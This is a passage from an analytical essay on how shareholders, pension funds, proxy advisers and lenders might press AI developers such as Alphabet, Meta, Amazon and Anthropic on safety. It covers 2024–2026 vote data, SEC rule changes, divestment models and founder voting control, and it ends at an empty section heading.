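AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta received average support of 21.4% in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). These figures understate support among ordinary investors, because founders hold 60.8% of the votes at Meta and 52.9% at Alphabet through shares with ten votes each. If the founders all voted no and everyone voted:

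support among outsiders = total support ÷ (1 − founders' share of the votes)

A proposal that received 10.2% of the vote at Meta would then have won 26% of the outside votes (10.2 ÷ 39.2). The table applies this correction to eight proposals from 2026. For Amazon, it leaves out founder Jeff Bezos's 9% of shares.

| Request | Company | Total support | Support among outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on whether AI and data centres threaten climate targets | Amazon | 18.4% | 20% |
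| The same | Alphabet | 7.4% | 16% |
| The same | Meta | 6.9% | 18% |
| Report on the risks of using outside data improperly in AI | Alphabet | 12.3% | 26% |
| The same | Meta | 10.2% | 26% |
| Independent assessment of how to limit false information from generative AI | Alphabet | 9.3% | 20% |
| Make the board's audit committee responsible for overseeing AI | Alphabet | 3.7% | 8% |
| Set up a council to represent workers on AI | Amazon | 0.001% | Almost none |

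The climate proposal seems far more popular at Amazon than at the other two companies before the correction, but the three results are close after it.

The correction is probably too small, because some outsiders don't vote. If only 80% of Meta's outside votes were cast, support among those who voted would be about 30%. A few insiders voting yes would lower the figure. The method puts outside support for giving every share one vote at 68% at Meta and 66% at Alphabet, which fits Glass Lewis's finding that a majority of independent shareholders wanted this change. But the change could not pass over the founders' opposition. Even if every outsider at Meta backed a proposal, it would get only 39.2% of the vote.

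Much of the fall in average support between 2025 and 2026 seems to come from new and less popular proposals, so it does not necessarily mean that investors lost interest in AI. The number of AI proposals reached double figures for the first time in 2026, and the workers' council proposal alone lowered the average noticeably. Among proposals voted on in both years, support for the data proposal rose from 9.9% to 10.2% at Meta and fell from 12.4% to 12.3% at Alphabet, while support for the climate proposal at Amazon fell from 20.1% to 18.4%.

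### No vote on catastrophe

The AI proposals that Glass Lewis describes from 2024 to 2026 covered discrimination, faked videos, targeted advertising, the environment and similar subjects. None was about catastrophic risk or loss of control over AI. Glass Lewis sorts the proposals by topic and does not list each one, so an exception is possible.

The proposal on false information, reproduced in PRI's *Report on Generative Artificial Intelligence Misinformation and Disinformation*, uses "existential threat" to mean a threat to the future of generative AI as a technology if people stop trusting what it produces.

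The audit committee proposal came closer. According to the text in PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, it would have made the committee oversee AI risks to the human rights of users and others. The committee could then have asked for the results of tests for biological weapons risks. The shareholder who filed the proposal complained that Alphabet had removed civil and human rights from two committees' duties in October 2025, and quoted Alphabet's risk factors to show that AI was a danger to the business. Shareholders can therefore use a risk factor to support a proposal even if they learn little from it.

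But only 8% of outside votes supported that proposal. Glass Lewis thinks investors did not want to overrule the board without a clear problem and a sensible solution, and may have worried that audit committees are already overloaded. The vote is therefore weak evidence of whether investors would support a narrower request, such as a yearly report on which dangerous-capability tests Alphabet's models had failed.

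Nobody could have made such a shareholder proposal at Anthropic's annual meeting before the company listed. Under the present rule, most people who bought shares in the offering cannot file one until November 2027, because they must first hold $25,000 of shares for a year.

### How the largest funds vote and engage

Index fund managers vote on behalf of the people whose money they invest. Grogan-Fenn (2026) notes in *Resolution Rejections* that BlackRock, Fidelity, State Street and Vanguard together own more than 21% of Amazon. If all four and Bezos had opposed the climate proposal, the 18.4% support it received would have been about a quarter of the remaining votes.

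Large asset managers often oppose such proposals. In the year to June 2024, Vanguard's funds supported none of the 400 environmental and social proposals they considered at US companies, and BlackRock supported about 4% of those it voted on worldwide. These figures cover many subjects besides AI, but they suggest that a proposal about harm to outsiders will have difficulty winning support unless managers believe the harm threatens the company's value.

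Asset managers prefer to raise most concerns in private. Their stewardship teams, the staff who deal with companies on voting and governance, ask to meet directors or executives, explain what they want changed and check on progress months later. If the company does nothing, the managers can vote against its directors. A company can admit a weakness more easily in such a meeting than in public, and a fund may get a promise without a vote. But outsiders can rarely tell what the fund asked for or whether it asked about safety. Diversified funds might have a reason to ask about safety, since a catastrophe would damage their other holdings, but they also profit from AI's growth.

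Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the world's largest, is more open about its votes. It announces them five days before a shareholder meeting, which gives other investors time to follow. In June 2026 it backed a proposal at Alphabet on government use of the company's technology.

Many smaller investors rely on proxy advisers, companies that recommend how to vote. The two largest are Institutional Shareholder Services and Glass Lewis. Glass Lewis's guidelines say it may recommend voting against directors if poor oversight of AI has materially harmed shareholders. That would cover an accident that had cost the company a lot of money, but not a near miss that hurt nobody. Glass Lewis has said it will stop in 2027 issuing a single standard set of recommendations, so investors may have to decide for themselves what they want from boards on AI.

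### The letter to Alphabet

More than 40 investors, led by Zevin Asset Management, supported the proposal on government use and wrote to Alphabet asking for a meeting. They wanted a report on whether gaps in the company's policies could let governments use its products for surveillance, censorship or targeting people. They cited Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government (Nolan, 2026, *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*).

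Marcela Pinilla of Zevin wanted to know whether Google could see how a government used its tools, and whether it would step in if it found misuse. Kamil Zabielski of Storebrand, a Norwegian asset manager, argued that failures could also hurt shareholders through legal and reputational damage. So the supporters presented the same facts as both ethically and financially important.

Alphabet's board recommended voting against the proposal, saying that the company already had a "robust, multi-layered framework for data privacy and security" and that its disclosures gave enough information. The Anti-Defamation League and JLens, an investment adviser guided by Jewish values, also opposed the proposal because they thought it singled out Israel.

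The coalition managed $1.15 trillion but held only about $2.2 billion of Alphabet's shares, or 0.05% of a company worth $4.4 trillion. The proposal failed. *2026 Shareholder Proposal Trends*, by Patterson, Harrison and Kalb, covers roughly 3,000 large US companies in the first half of the year, and every other environmental or social proposal at those companies failed too. Investors there gave most support to traditional governance proposals, such as electing every director each year.

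### Proposals for 2027

Some investors are now asking whether the money spent on AI will pay off. On 30 November 2026, SOC Investment Group, which works with union-sponsored pension funds, announced proposals at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. According to the group's *Artificial Intelligence*, none of the four has published how much revenue its AI products earn or how much they would need to provide a competitive return.

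The Amazon version calls for a report on the return on the company's data centres, its own models and its investments in AI developers. SOC Investment Group says that Amazon's capital spending will reach about $220 billion in 2026, up from $4.6 billion in 2015, and that its free cash flow over the past year was −$42 billion. The group argues that shareholders are "flying blind" without the report.

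This information could improve or reduce safety. If returns turned out to be poor, shareholders might persuade Amazon to slow its spending on AI, but they might equally press the developers it finances to release products sooner. The proposal does not cover dangerous models.

In October 2026 SOC also asked Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley, three of the banks selling Anthropic's shares, to postpone the company's public offering. The banks went ahead a month later.

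### SEC staff stop refereeing

Before November 2025, a company that wanted to exclude a shareholder proposal usually asked SEC staff for a no-action letter, which says that the staff will not recommend action against the company. On 17 November, the staff announced that, with limited exceptions, they would not answer such requests for the season ending in September 2026, according to O'Melveny (2026). If a company said it had a reasonable basis for excluding a proposal, the staff would send a letter based only on that statement. In August 2026, the staff stopped responding altogether, according to A&O Shearman.

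In 2025, Amazon tried to exclude twelve shareholder proposals. SEC staff agreed that it could exclude five, shareholders withdrew three, and the other four went to a vote. In 2026, Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none went to a vote. Alphabet filed only one exclusion notice in 2026, and Meta filed none.

One of the seven shareholder proposals at Amazon, from the American Baptist Home Mission Society, was about responsible AI. Amazon excluded it because earlier versions had received too little support. Under the 2020 rule, a company can leave out a repeated proposal if its latest support was below 5% when it has been voted on once recently, 15% when twice, or 25% when three or more times. Grogan-Fenn therefore thinks that SEC staff might have allowed this exclusion anyway. Amazon excluded two of the other proposals, including one on lobbying, on the more disputed ground of "micromanagement",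 meaning that they interfered too closely in how managers run the business.

The thresholds are especially hard to meet at companies controlled by their founders. At Meta, if the founders vote no, a proposal needs about 38% of outside votes to reach 15% of all votes, and about 64% to reach 25%. The data proposal won roughly a quarter of outside votes in 2026 but only 10.2% of all votes, below the 15% needed after two votes to stop Meta from excluding it in 2027.

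Shareholders can still fight the exclusion of a proposal. In *ICCR & Shareholder Rights Group Call for Good Faith Engagement*, Morrison (2026) reports that two groups of active shareholders warned companies of campaigns against their directors, proposals from the floor of the meeting and lawsuits. In at least one case, a federal court ordered a company to include a proposal. SEC Chairman Paul Atkins pointed out in July that shareholders had filed only six such lawsuits and said the staff's withdrawal "did not create the chaos that many feared" (quoted in *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance).

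But a count of lawsuits leaves out shareholders who gave up before filing. Patterson and colleagues cite estimates that submissions fell by as much as 40% to 50% from 2025, though they think other factors probably contributed. Companies included a larger share of the proposals they received in their proxy statements, often because they expected investors to vote them down.

### The proposal to end Rule 14a-8

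On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal Rule 14a-8. *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) would leave shareholder proposals to state law and each company's governing documents. Atkins (2026), in *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8, Amend Rule 14a-4*, argued that Congress never gave the SEC power to decide what shareholders may vote on. He denied trying to silence shareholders and expected states to compete by writing sensible rules.

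Texas law shows what such rules might look like. It lets companies limit proposals to shareholders who own at least $1 million of shares or 3% of the votes, according to Mondaq. Those shareholders must also seek support from holders of at least 67% of the votes. SpaceX is a Texas company, so it could require a $1 million holding, 40 times the $25,000 that the federal rule requires of an investor who has held shares for one year. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, has no law requiring companies to print shareholders' proposals.

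If shareholders had no right to use the company's documents, they would generally have to prepare and send out their own, as Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule* explains. A pension fund could afford this, but a church or a retired engineer with $25,000 of shares probably could not.

The SEC's plan would create a new obstacle even for a shareholder who paid for a campaign. Suppose that investors with 40% of the votes return the company's proxy card, which omits her proposal on safety testing. Today, the company may not use those votes against her proposal if she has contacted enough other shareholders. Under the plan it could, except for the votes of investors who ticked a box to forbid it.

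The SEC (2026) also wants to stop accepting notices of exempt solicitation. Shareholders use these filings to urge others to vote a certain way without collecting proxies themselves. Supporters of the Alphabet proposal on false information filed one. Shareholders could still make their case on a website, but investors would no longer find it among the company's SEC filings.

None of this is final, and the SEC allowed 60 days for comments. Hester Peirce resigned in October, leaving only Atkins and Mark Uyeda on the commission, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for October 2026* (2026).

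### Who should decide what goes to a vote

Atkins complains of a "tyranny of the minority". According to EIN Presswire's *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime*, he said that one person was behind about 41% of the proposals shareholders voted on in the 2026 season, and that only 8% of that person's proposals won a majority. Kristen Malinconico of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, likewise argues that special interests abuse the system at the expense of people saving for retirement. A shareholder with $2,000 of stock can make a company spend far more than that on lawyers.

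An advisory vote does not bind a company, and many shareholders may agree with a proposal that falls short of a majority. Majority support is an especially poor measure of shareholder agreement at Alphabet and Meta, where the founders can defeat any proposal. The many proposals filed by one person are also weak evidence about the AI proposals, which came from several religious, environmental and conservative groups.

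The legal objection is more serious. In its proposal to rescind Rule 14a-8, the SEC says that "longevity is not a substitute for legal authority", as quoted in National Law Review's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Rule 14a-8*. If judges agree, the rule's usefulness will not be grounds for keeping it. The SEC took a different view in 2022, when its *Shareholder Proposals under Rule 14a-8* called the shareholder proposal process "a cornerstone of engagement between shareholders and company management".

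Investors who want to keep the rule say it gives both sides a cheap way to settle disputes. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large funds, called SEC staff a "fair arbiter" in its *Letter to the SEC Regarding Rule 14a-8 Proposals* (2026) and argued that companies also benefited from the staff's opinions. A coalition of investor groups warned that repeal "would upset a longstanding balance", according to ESG Dive.

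Judging by past votes, repealing the rule would take little away from people worried about an AI catastrophe, since they have apparently never used it to raise that concern. But repeal would come just as SpaceX and Anthropic faced their first public shareholders. Under the rule, those shareholders could make each board answer a question about safety in print, although they could not outvote the founders.

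### When investors act together

Large funds also face limits on private engagement. An investor that owns more than 5% of a class of a company's voting shares must report its stake. A passive investor can file a short form, Schedule 13G, but one that tries to influence control of the company must file the longer Schedule 13D and update it much more often. BlackRock and Vanguard own more than 5% of so many companies that having to file Schedule 13D instead would be a heavy burden.

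In February 2025, SEC staff warned that a fund could lose its eligibility to file Schedule 13G, the shorter ownership form for passive investors, by pressing for a specific change and making its votes for directors depend on the result. For example, a manager with 6% of an AI developer might have to file the longer Schedule 13D if it told the board that it would oppose the directors unless they delayed a model until outsiders had tested it. Debevoise's *SEC Provides Additional Clarification Around Schedule 13G Eligibility for Shareholder Engagements* (2026) describes further guidance, from September 2026, on the ordinary conversations that funds can still have.

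On 7 October, the SEC published a report about Climate Action 100+, a coalition that presses companies on climate change. Some of its members had supported rebel candidates for ExxonMobil's board in 2021. The SEC brought no charges against BlackRock, Vanguard or State Street but expressed "serious concerns", according to *SEC spares fund giants charges but warns on Exxon climate campaign* (Almazora, 2026).

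The SEC's main concern was that investors can form a group without signing an agreement. A group has to add its members' shares together, so investors with 2% each could pass the 5% threshold. Legal 500's *SEC Issues Section 21(a) Report On Investor Coalitions, “Group” Formation* (2026) lists two warning signs: the coalition flags particular votes to its members, or it pressures those who vote differently. The SEC says the same analysis applies to coalitions on other subjects, which would include AI safety.

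There is a reasonable case for these rules, because other shareholders should know if funds with a quarter of the votes agree in private to replace a board. The rules don't forbid cooperation, and the report found no violation. But the rules mainly discourage large managers from cooperating. Zevin's coalition held far less than 5% of Alphabet, while the managers with enough shares to worry a board have the most to lose from joining a coalition.

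### Does engagement change what companies do?

*Active Ownership* (Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li, 2015) studied a large investor's private records of 2,152 attempts to change environmental, social or governance practices at 613 US companies between 1999 and 2009. About 18% succeeded, taking a year and a half on average. Over the year after the investor first made contact, the shares of companies where it succeeded did about 7% better than expected, while the shares of companies where it failed did not perform significantly differently from expected.

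The investor judged its own success, which may have made its record look better. Companies may also have accepted the requests that were good for profits anyway, so the gains do not show that shareholders would be rewarded for precautions that cost money. The investor succeeded more often on environmental and social questions when it worked with others. The SEC's report could make such cooperation harder.

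Caroline Flammer, Michael Toffel and Kala Viswanathan (2021), in *Shareholder Activism and Firms' Voluntary Disclosure of Climate Change Risks*, found that large US companies disclosed more about climate risks after shareholders filed environmental proposals. The effect was stronger when institutional investors, especially long-term ones, filed the proposals. A proposal can thus lead to more disclosure without winning a vote, but the study does not show that the companies became less dangerous.

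*The Big Three and Corporate Carbon Emissions Around the World* (Azar et al., 2021) found that companies in which BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street owned more shares went on to emit less carbon. This is a correlation, and the funds may have owned more shares in companies that would have cut their emissions anyway.

These studies give some reason to expect that investors could persuade an AI developer to publish its test results or put a board member in charge of safety. Asking it to delay a profitable model is a much larger request. Engagement may also be too slow, because a developer can release several new models in the year and a half that a successful engagement took in Dimson's study.

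## Selling shares and the cost of capital

Investors who fail to change a company's behavior through votes or private meetings can sell their shares. A sale takes no money out of the company, because another investor buys the shares. It can hurt the company only indirectly, by lowering the share price and making it more expensive to raise money later.

### How selling could change a company

*The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* (Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner, 2001) models what happens when "green" investors refuse to own shares in companies that pollute. The other investors then have to hold all of the polluters' shares. This exposes them to more of the polluters' risk, which they accept only at a lower share price. The lower price raises the polluters' cost of capital, which is the return they have to offer investors. Some projects are then no longer worth financing, so the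 polluters invest less.

A polluter can win back the green investors by cleaning up, and it will do so if the rise in its share price is worth more than the clean-up costs. Whether polluters clean up depends heavily on how much money the green investors control. Using realistic numbers, Heinkel and colleagues found that green investors would need to control more than 20% of all invested funds before any polluter would reform, and at the time they controlled at most 10%.

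Suppose 100 equally rich investors each own one of a company's 100 shares. If 20 of them refuse to hold any, the other 80 must own 1.25 shares each. If 50 refuse, the others must own two each. When investors with a fraction γ of all wealth refuse, the others must increase their holdings by γ ÷ (1 − γ) of the original amount.

### The effect on the cost of capital

Two finance professors, Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, argue that selling has almost no effect at present. Slides from an earlier presentation by Berk and van Binsbergen (2023) give their formula:

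increase in cost of capital ≈ MRP × V × γ ÷ (1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)

MRP is the market risk premium, the extra return investors want for holding shares instead of safe assets. V is the fraction of the stock market's total value made up by the targeted companies. The correlation ρ measures how closely the targeted shares move with other shares, where 1 means they move in perfect step. If ρ is close to 1, investors can replace other shares with the targeted ones without taking on much more risk, so the price of the targeted shares barely has to fall.

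Berk and van Binsbergen set the premium at 6%, V at 27%, γ at 2% and ρ at 0.93:

6% × 0.27 × (0.02 ÷ 0.98) × (1 − 0.93²) ≈ 0.0044%

A company that had to offer investors 8% a year would now have to offer 8.0044%. Industry groups have claimed that ethical investors hold as much as 33% of all wealth, but even that share would raise the required return by only about 0.11 percentage points. The two professors conclude that more than 80% of investors would have to refuse to hold the shares before companies changed their plans.

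They also checked what happened when companies joined or left FTSE4Good, a stock index for companies that meet social and environmental standards. Joining raised a company's share price by 0.24%, too little to distinguish from zero. This is weak evidence about the effect of a large boycott, because the biggest fund tracking such an index held only $12 billion in 2021, when the US market was worth about $50 trillion.

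Suppose investors boycott one AI developer that makes up 2% of the market, rather than a quarter of the market, and its shares have a correlation of 0.6 with other shares. The short formula assumes that the targeted shares are about as volatile as the market. If this developer's shares are twice as volatile as the market, the full formula gives an effect four times as large. The table also uses the earlier valuation example, in which investors require an 8% return and profits grow by 4%.

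| Wealth that refuses to hold the developer | Increase in required return | Fall in the developer's value |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.006 percentage points | 0.2% |
| 10% | 0.034 percentage points | 0.8% |
| 20% | 0.077 percentage points | 1.9% |
| 50% | 0.31 percentage points | 7.1% |
| 80% | 1.23 percentage points | 23.5% |

If a precaution would cost 2% of the developer's value, or $30 billion for a company worth $1.5 trillion, investors with about 21% of all wealth would have to refuse to own its shares until it adopted the precaution. If the boycotting investors had less wealth than that, the developer's shareholders would be better off accepting the boycott than paying for the precaution.

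### What past boycotts achieved

The campaign against apartheid was probably the most famous attempt to change companies by selling their shares. By the end of the 1980s, many American universities, cities and state pension funds had sold or restricted their shares in companies that did business in South Africa. In a 1999 paper on the boycott, Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and Paul Wazzan examined share prices around the main political and investor announcements. They found no clear effect on the value of the targeted companies or on South Africa's financial markets.

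The campaign may still have worked in ways that an event study of share prices would not capture, for example by drawing attention to apartheid and building support for government sanctions.

Tobacco, alcohol and gambling companies have faced a longer and quieter boycott. In *The Price of Sin* (2009), Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk found that pension funds and similar institutions owned less of these companies than of comparable ones. Between 1965 and 2006, the "sin" shares also returned about 0.26 percentage points a month more than comparable shares, or roughly 3 percentage points a year. Companies whose shares must offer higher returns have a higher cost of capital, so the effect looks far bigger than Berk and van Binsbergen's formula predicts.

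But the boycott may not explain all of the extra return. Hong and Kacperczyk thought investors also wanted compensation for the risk of lawsuits, which was large for tobacco companies. David Blitz and Frank Fabozzi later attributed the extra return to features that sin companies share with other successful companies, such as high profitability. Tobacco companies earn plenty of cash and rarely need to sell new shares, so a low share price has done little to stop them making cigarettes.

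Raising a harmful company's cost of capital can even lead it to do more harm. In *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue compared how companies' emissions changed when their financing costs rose or fell. High-emission companies polluted more when their costs rose, probably because they put off buying cleaner equipment that would take years to pay for itself. Low-emission companies' emissions hardly changed when their costs fell, because they had little pollution left to cut. For the same revenue, the average high-emission company emitted 261 times as much as the average low-emission one.

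An AI developer short of money might likewise release a model early and postpone safety research. When Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors in May 2026, it said the money would help pay for safety research and more computing power. Investors who withhold money can't choose which of the two the company cuts. But a shortage of money could also slow the dangerous work, because training a larger model costs a great deal before the model earns anything. Hartzmark and Shue's evidence is about pollution and doesn't settle which effect would be stronger at an AI developer.

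### Selling compared with voting

In *Exit versus Voice* (2022), Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales compared selling shares with voting them in a model where some investors care about harm to others. If most investors care even slightly, voting leads the company to the choice that is best for society, because each of them pays only a tiny part of the cost, as in Hart and Zingales's earlier argument. The selfish shareholders also have to pay their part once the majority has voted.

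Selling works less well, even with the same investors. As the price falls, selfish investors buy more shares, which undoes part of the effect. People who care only slightly will also be tempted to buy. Broccardo and her co-authors found that selling leads to the best outcome only if everybody cares a lot.

Selling shares works better than voting when most investors are purely selfish. Those investors would vote down any proposal for reform, but they cannot stop a minority from selling. The lower share price may then persuade some companies to reform, though usually too few.

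At Anthropic and SpaceX, the founders' voting control has much the same effect as a selfish majority, since outside shareholders cannot win a vote the founders oppose. So selling could be the better choice there even if most outside shareholders care about safety. But an investor who sells can no longer question the board, and the company has a reason to change only if it believes she would buy again. A fund that sells gives managers a goal only if it states its condition for returning, such as "We will buy again when an outside evaluator can stop a release."

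### How much outside money the developers need

Investors were eager to buy both companies' shares. SpaceX's shares opened at $150, above their $135 offer price. Anthropic increased its offering from 825 million shares to about 980 million and still priced them above its announced range, according to The Tech Portal.

Hoffer (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO Is Funded by Other People's Pensions*, writes that index funds bought roughly a quarter of the SpaceX shares on offer, and might have to buy about $200 billion more if half of the company's shares became freely tradable. A fund that follows an index has little choice but to buy whatever the index contains, including developers it considers reckless. But index funds don't buy extra shares just because the price has dropped. If ethical investors sold, investors other than index funds would have to buy everything they sold, so the price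 might fall further than Berk and van Binsbergen's formula suggests.

A fall in the share price now would not affect the money Anthropic has already raised. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Potential Bond Issues May Be Rated Junk Despite $1.1 Trillion Valuation*, the shares fell to $81.90 in the week after the listing, below the offer price.

By the earlier estimate, Anthropic would have about $239 billion in reserves after the listing, or about $203 billion using NDTV Profit's lower figure for its cash. The Tech Portal puts the company's purchase and lease commitments for the next 12 months at $69.8 billion, so either amount would cover them about three times over without any revenue from customers.

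About $447.5 billion of Anthropic's commitments falls due by the end of 2030, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears* (2026). Anthropic's reserves would cover only about half of that, so the rest must come from customers or new investors and lenders. If revenue keeps growing at its current pace, customers may pay for most of it. If growth stalls, Anthropic will need outside capital just when investors are least keen to provide it, which would make a boycott more damaging.

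Suppliers would probably step in first. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC bought the $26 billion of shares in the private placement. Anthropic can borrow another $77 billion from Amazon, Broadcom and Google through notes that convert into shares, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026). These companies have a reason to finance Anthropic that a pension fund lacks, because it spends much of the money on their chips and data centres. A supplier might accept a poor return on its shares to keep a large customer.

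SpaceX competes with Anthropic but also depends on its orders. It rents computing capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month under an agreement that runs to May 2029, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Either company can cancel with 90 days' notice. A large supplier that threatened to cancel over safety would therefore have far more influence than a fund that sold a few million shares, although the supplier would lose the revenue if it followed through.

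OpenAI may be easier for investors to influence because it is still private and has to persuade them to invest each time it needs new money. Its smaller fundraising target in December showed that they can hold back. Berk and van Binsbergen doubt that holding back helps if the investment looks profitable, because other investors will usually provide the money.

### Funds that stayed away

As of early December 2026, no fund is known to have excluded a frontier developer because of AI safety. The nearest case is PFA, Denmark's largest pension company, which did not take part in Anthropic's offering. Rasmus Bessing, its director of responsible investment, said in *Danmarks største pensionsselskab siger nej* (Krog, 2026) that the price was higher than expected, that PFA already owned many technology shares, and that the uncertainty was great. He could not remember an offering with such a wide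 range of possible outcomes, from curing diseases to threatening humanity. But he treated the danger as a source of uncertainty for investors, and PFA did not rule out buying later.

Several Danish funds rejected SpaceX for other reasons. AkademikerPension, which manages $25 billion, called the company "grossly overvalued" and objected to Elon Musk's control of about 80% of the votes. The fund told Schwartzkopff that it would probably own OpenAI through index funds if OpenAI listed (*Danish pension fund blacklists SpaceX over 'catastrophic governance'*). Velliv also objected to SpaceX's valuation and to shareholders' lack of influence, according to B.T.'s *Flere danske pensionsselskaber holder fingrene fra SpaceX* (2026). Pædagogernes Pension, whose members mostly work in childcare, refused to buy shares because SpaceX does military work, according to HeadTopics' *Danske pensionskasser boykooter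 SpaceX på grund af våbenforbindelser og ledelsesrisici*.

These decisions hardly affected the sale. If AkademikerPension had put 1% of its money into SpaceX, it would have bought $250 million of shares, or a third of 1% of the $75 billion offering. *SpaceX får lavest mulige esg-score* (Gelbjerg-Hansen, 2026) reported that the index provider MSCI gave SpaceX its lowest rating on environmental, social and governance issues shortly before the listing. Investors bought the shares anyway.

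Mark Levine, who oversees New York City's pension funds, asked Anthropic to postpone its listing until it had dealt with concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development, according to cash.ch's *Pensionskassen fordern Verschiebung von Anthropic-Börsengang*. The funds managed $330 billion but had only $7 million in Anthropic, so they had almost nothing to sell. Once Anthropic joined the main indexes, their index funds would buy its shares automatically.

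Excluding the largest technology companies is harder still. In November 2025, Norway suspended the ethics rules of its $2.1 trillion wealth fund because they might have forced it to sell Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet over their work for Israel. The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund’s ethics rules* (2025) reports that the seven biggest American technology companies made up more than 15% of the fund's shares. Jens Stoltenberg, the finance minister, feared that the fund could no longer serve as a broad index fund without them. The fund's existing bans on weapons and tobacco companies have lowered its benchmark's return by only about 0.04 percentage points a year, according to Sky News Arabia's *صندوق الثروة النرويجي*, but those industries are a much smaller part of the market.

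### Lenders as a check on risk

Lenders have less to gain from risk than shareholders do. If a risky model succeeds, a lender still gets only the agreed interest, but if it bankrupts the company, the lender may lose the loan.

Suppose a developer has assets worth $150 billion and owes $100 billion. It can rush out a model that has an even chance of raising the value of its assets to $260 billion or cutting it to $60 billion.

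| | Without the rushed model | Average result with it |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | $50 billion | $80 billion |
| Lenders | $100 billion | $80 billion |
| Total | $150 billion | $160 billion |

Shareholders would gain $30 billion on average from the gamble, and lenders would lose $20 billion. Lenders who expect this loss can charge more interest or write limits into the loan agreement. Either step could also protect outsiders, if the accidents that bankrupt a developer are the same ones that hurt outsiders.

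Anthropic's lenders charge more when they take more risk. In a $35 billion deal to finance its chips, the part guaranteed by Broadcom pays 5.75% interest, while the part that depends on Anthropic's own ability to pay carries 8.5%, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic Secures BB+ Credit Rating*. On $100 billion of borrowing, that difference of 2.75 percentage points would cost $2.75 billion a year. Based on the figures in the earlier table, a share boycott by investors with 10% of all wealth would add only $34 million a year to the cost of raising the same amount.

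If lenders expected to recover nothing after a failure, the higher rate would compensate them for about a 2.5% chance of failure each year. That figure would have to cover every way Anthropic could fail, including weak sales and excessive spending. Nobody can tell how much of it, if any, reflects the danger of an AI accident.

Credit ratings affect who can lend to a company, because many pension funds and insurers cannot buy bonds rated below investment grade, known as junk bonds. The American market for investment-grade company bonds is worth $8.6 trillion, compared with $1.7 trillion for junk bonds, according to NDTV Profit. The rating agency KBRA gave Anthropic BB+ in June, one level below investment grade, and bond managers expect the larger agencies to give similar ratings. A developer that wants to borrow hundreds of billions of dollars therefore has a strong reason to improve its rating.

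So far, the discussion of Anthropic's credit rating has been about money. Tony Trzcinka, a bond manager at Impax Asset Management, told The Business Times that agencies would look at the company's spending commitments, short history and circular dealings with suppliers. KBRA had only limited financial information when it set its rating. An agency would also have a financial reason to ask for safety test results if a serious accident could stop Anthropic repaying its debts.

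Guarantees make lenders less interested in such questions. CoinGape's *Blackstone Warns Anthropic Could Receive High Junk Credit Rating Following IPO* reports that Broadcom guaranteed more than $42 billion in a later $63 billion deal for Anthropic's chips. Those lenders mainly need to know whether Broadcom can pay. Broadcom takes on the risk and could demand safety conditions in return, but it also profits from selling the chips.

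Like shareholders, lenders can lose no more than they put in, however many people an accident hurts, and they have no financial reason to charge extra for the risk of extinction.

Lenders would not always want a developer to be more careful. A long safety pause would cut Anthropic's revenue faster than its costs, making it less likely to repay its debts. A lender might support a short delay to fix a model that could bankrupt the company, but oppose a long one that mainly protected outsiders.

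## Who controls the AI developers

Outside shareholders at most frontier AI developers would lose a vote on a safety demand even if they all supported it. The table shows who holds power at the main developers and at the two large companies that finance them. Its voting percentages come from the filings and figures in earlier sections.

| Company | Who decides | Can outside shareholders outvote them? |
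|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seven founders, with 50.1% of general votes; a trust elects four of seven directors | No |
| OpenAI | A non-profit foundation, which appoints every director | No |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk, with about 80% of votes | No |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with 60.8% | No |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with 52.9% | No |
| Microsoft | No controlling shareholder | Yes |
| Amazon | No controlling shareholder; Jeff Bezos owns about 9% | Yes |

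### Founders with ten votes a share

At Meta and Alphabet, the founders hold shares with ten votes each, while most public investors hold shares with one. If founders own a fraction f of a company's shares, and everyone else has one vote per share, then:

founders' part of the vote = 10f ÷ (10f + 1 − f)

If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, the founder has a majority of the votes once they own more than one eleventh of the shares, or about 9.1%. A founder with 13% of the shares has about 60% of the votes, which is roughly Zuckerberg's position at Meta.

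Alphabet also has non-voting shares, so it can pay its staff in stock without diluting Page and Brin's voting control. Meta announced a similar class in October 2026, and a shareholder challenged the plan in a Delaware court within a week, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). Zuckerberg could sell such shares and keep all his votes.

Supervoting shares are meant to protect founders from shareholder pressure, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. SpaceX's supervoting shares give Musk a majority of the votes.

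Microsoft and Amazon give every share one vote, so their investors could replace the board. But they have little say over the AI developers those companies finance. Amazon's Anthropic shares carry no vote on general matters, and Microsoft cannot appoint OpenAI's directors. If Amazon's shareholders wanted Anthropic to delay a model, they could at most make Amazon use its contracts with Anthropic or withhold new money.

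### Anthropic's founders and trust

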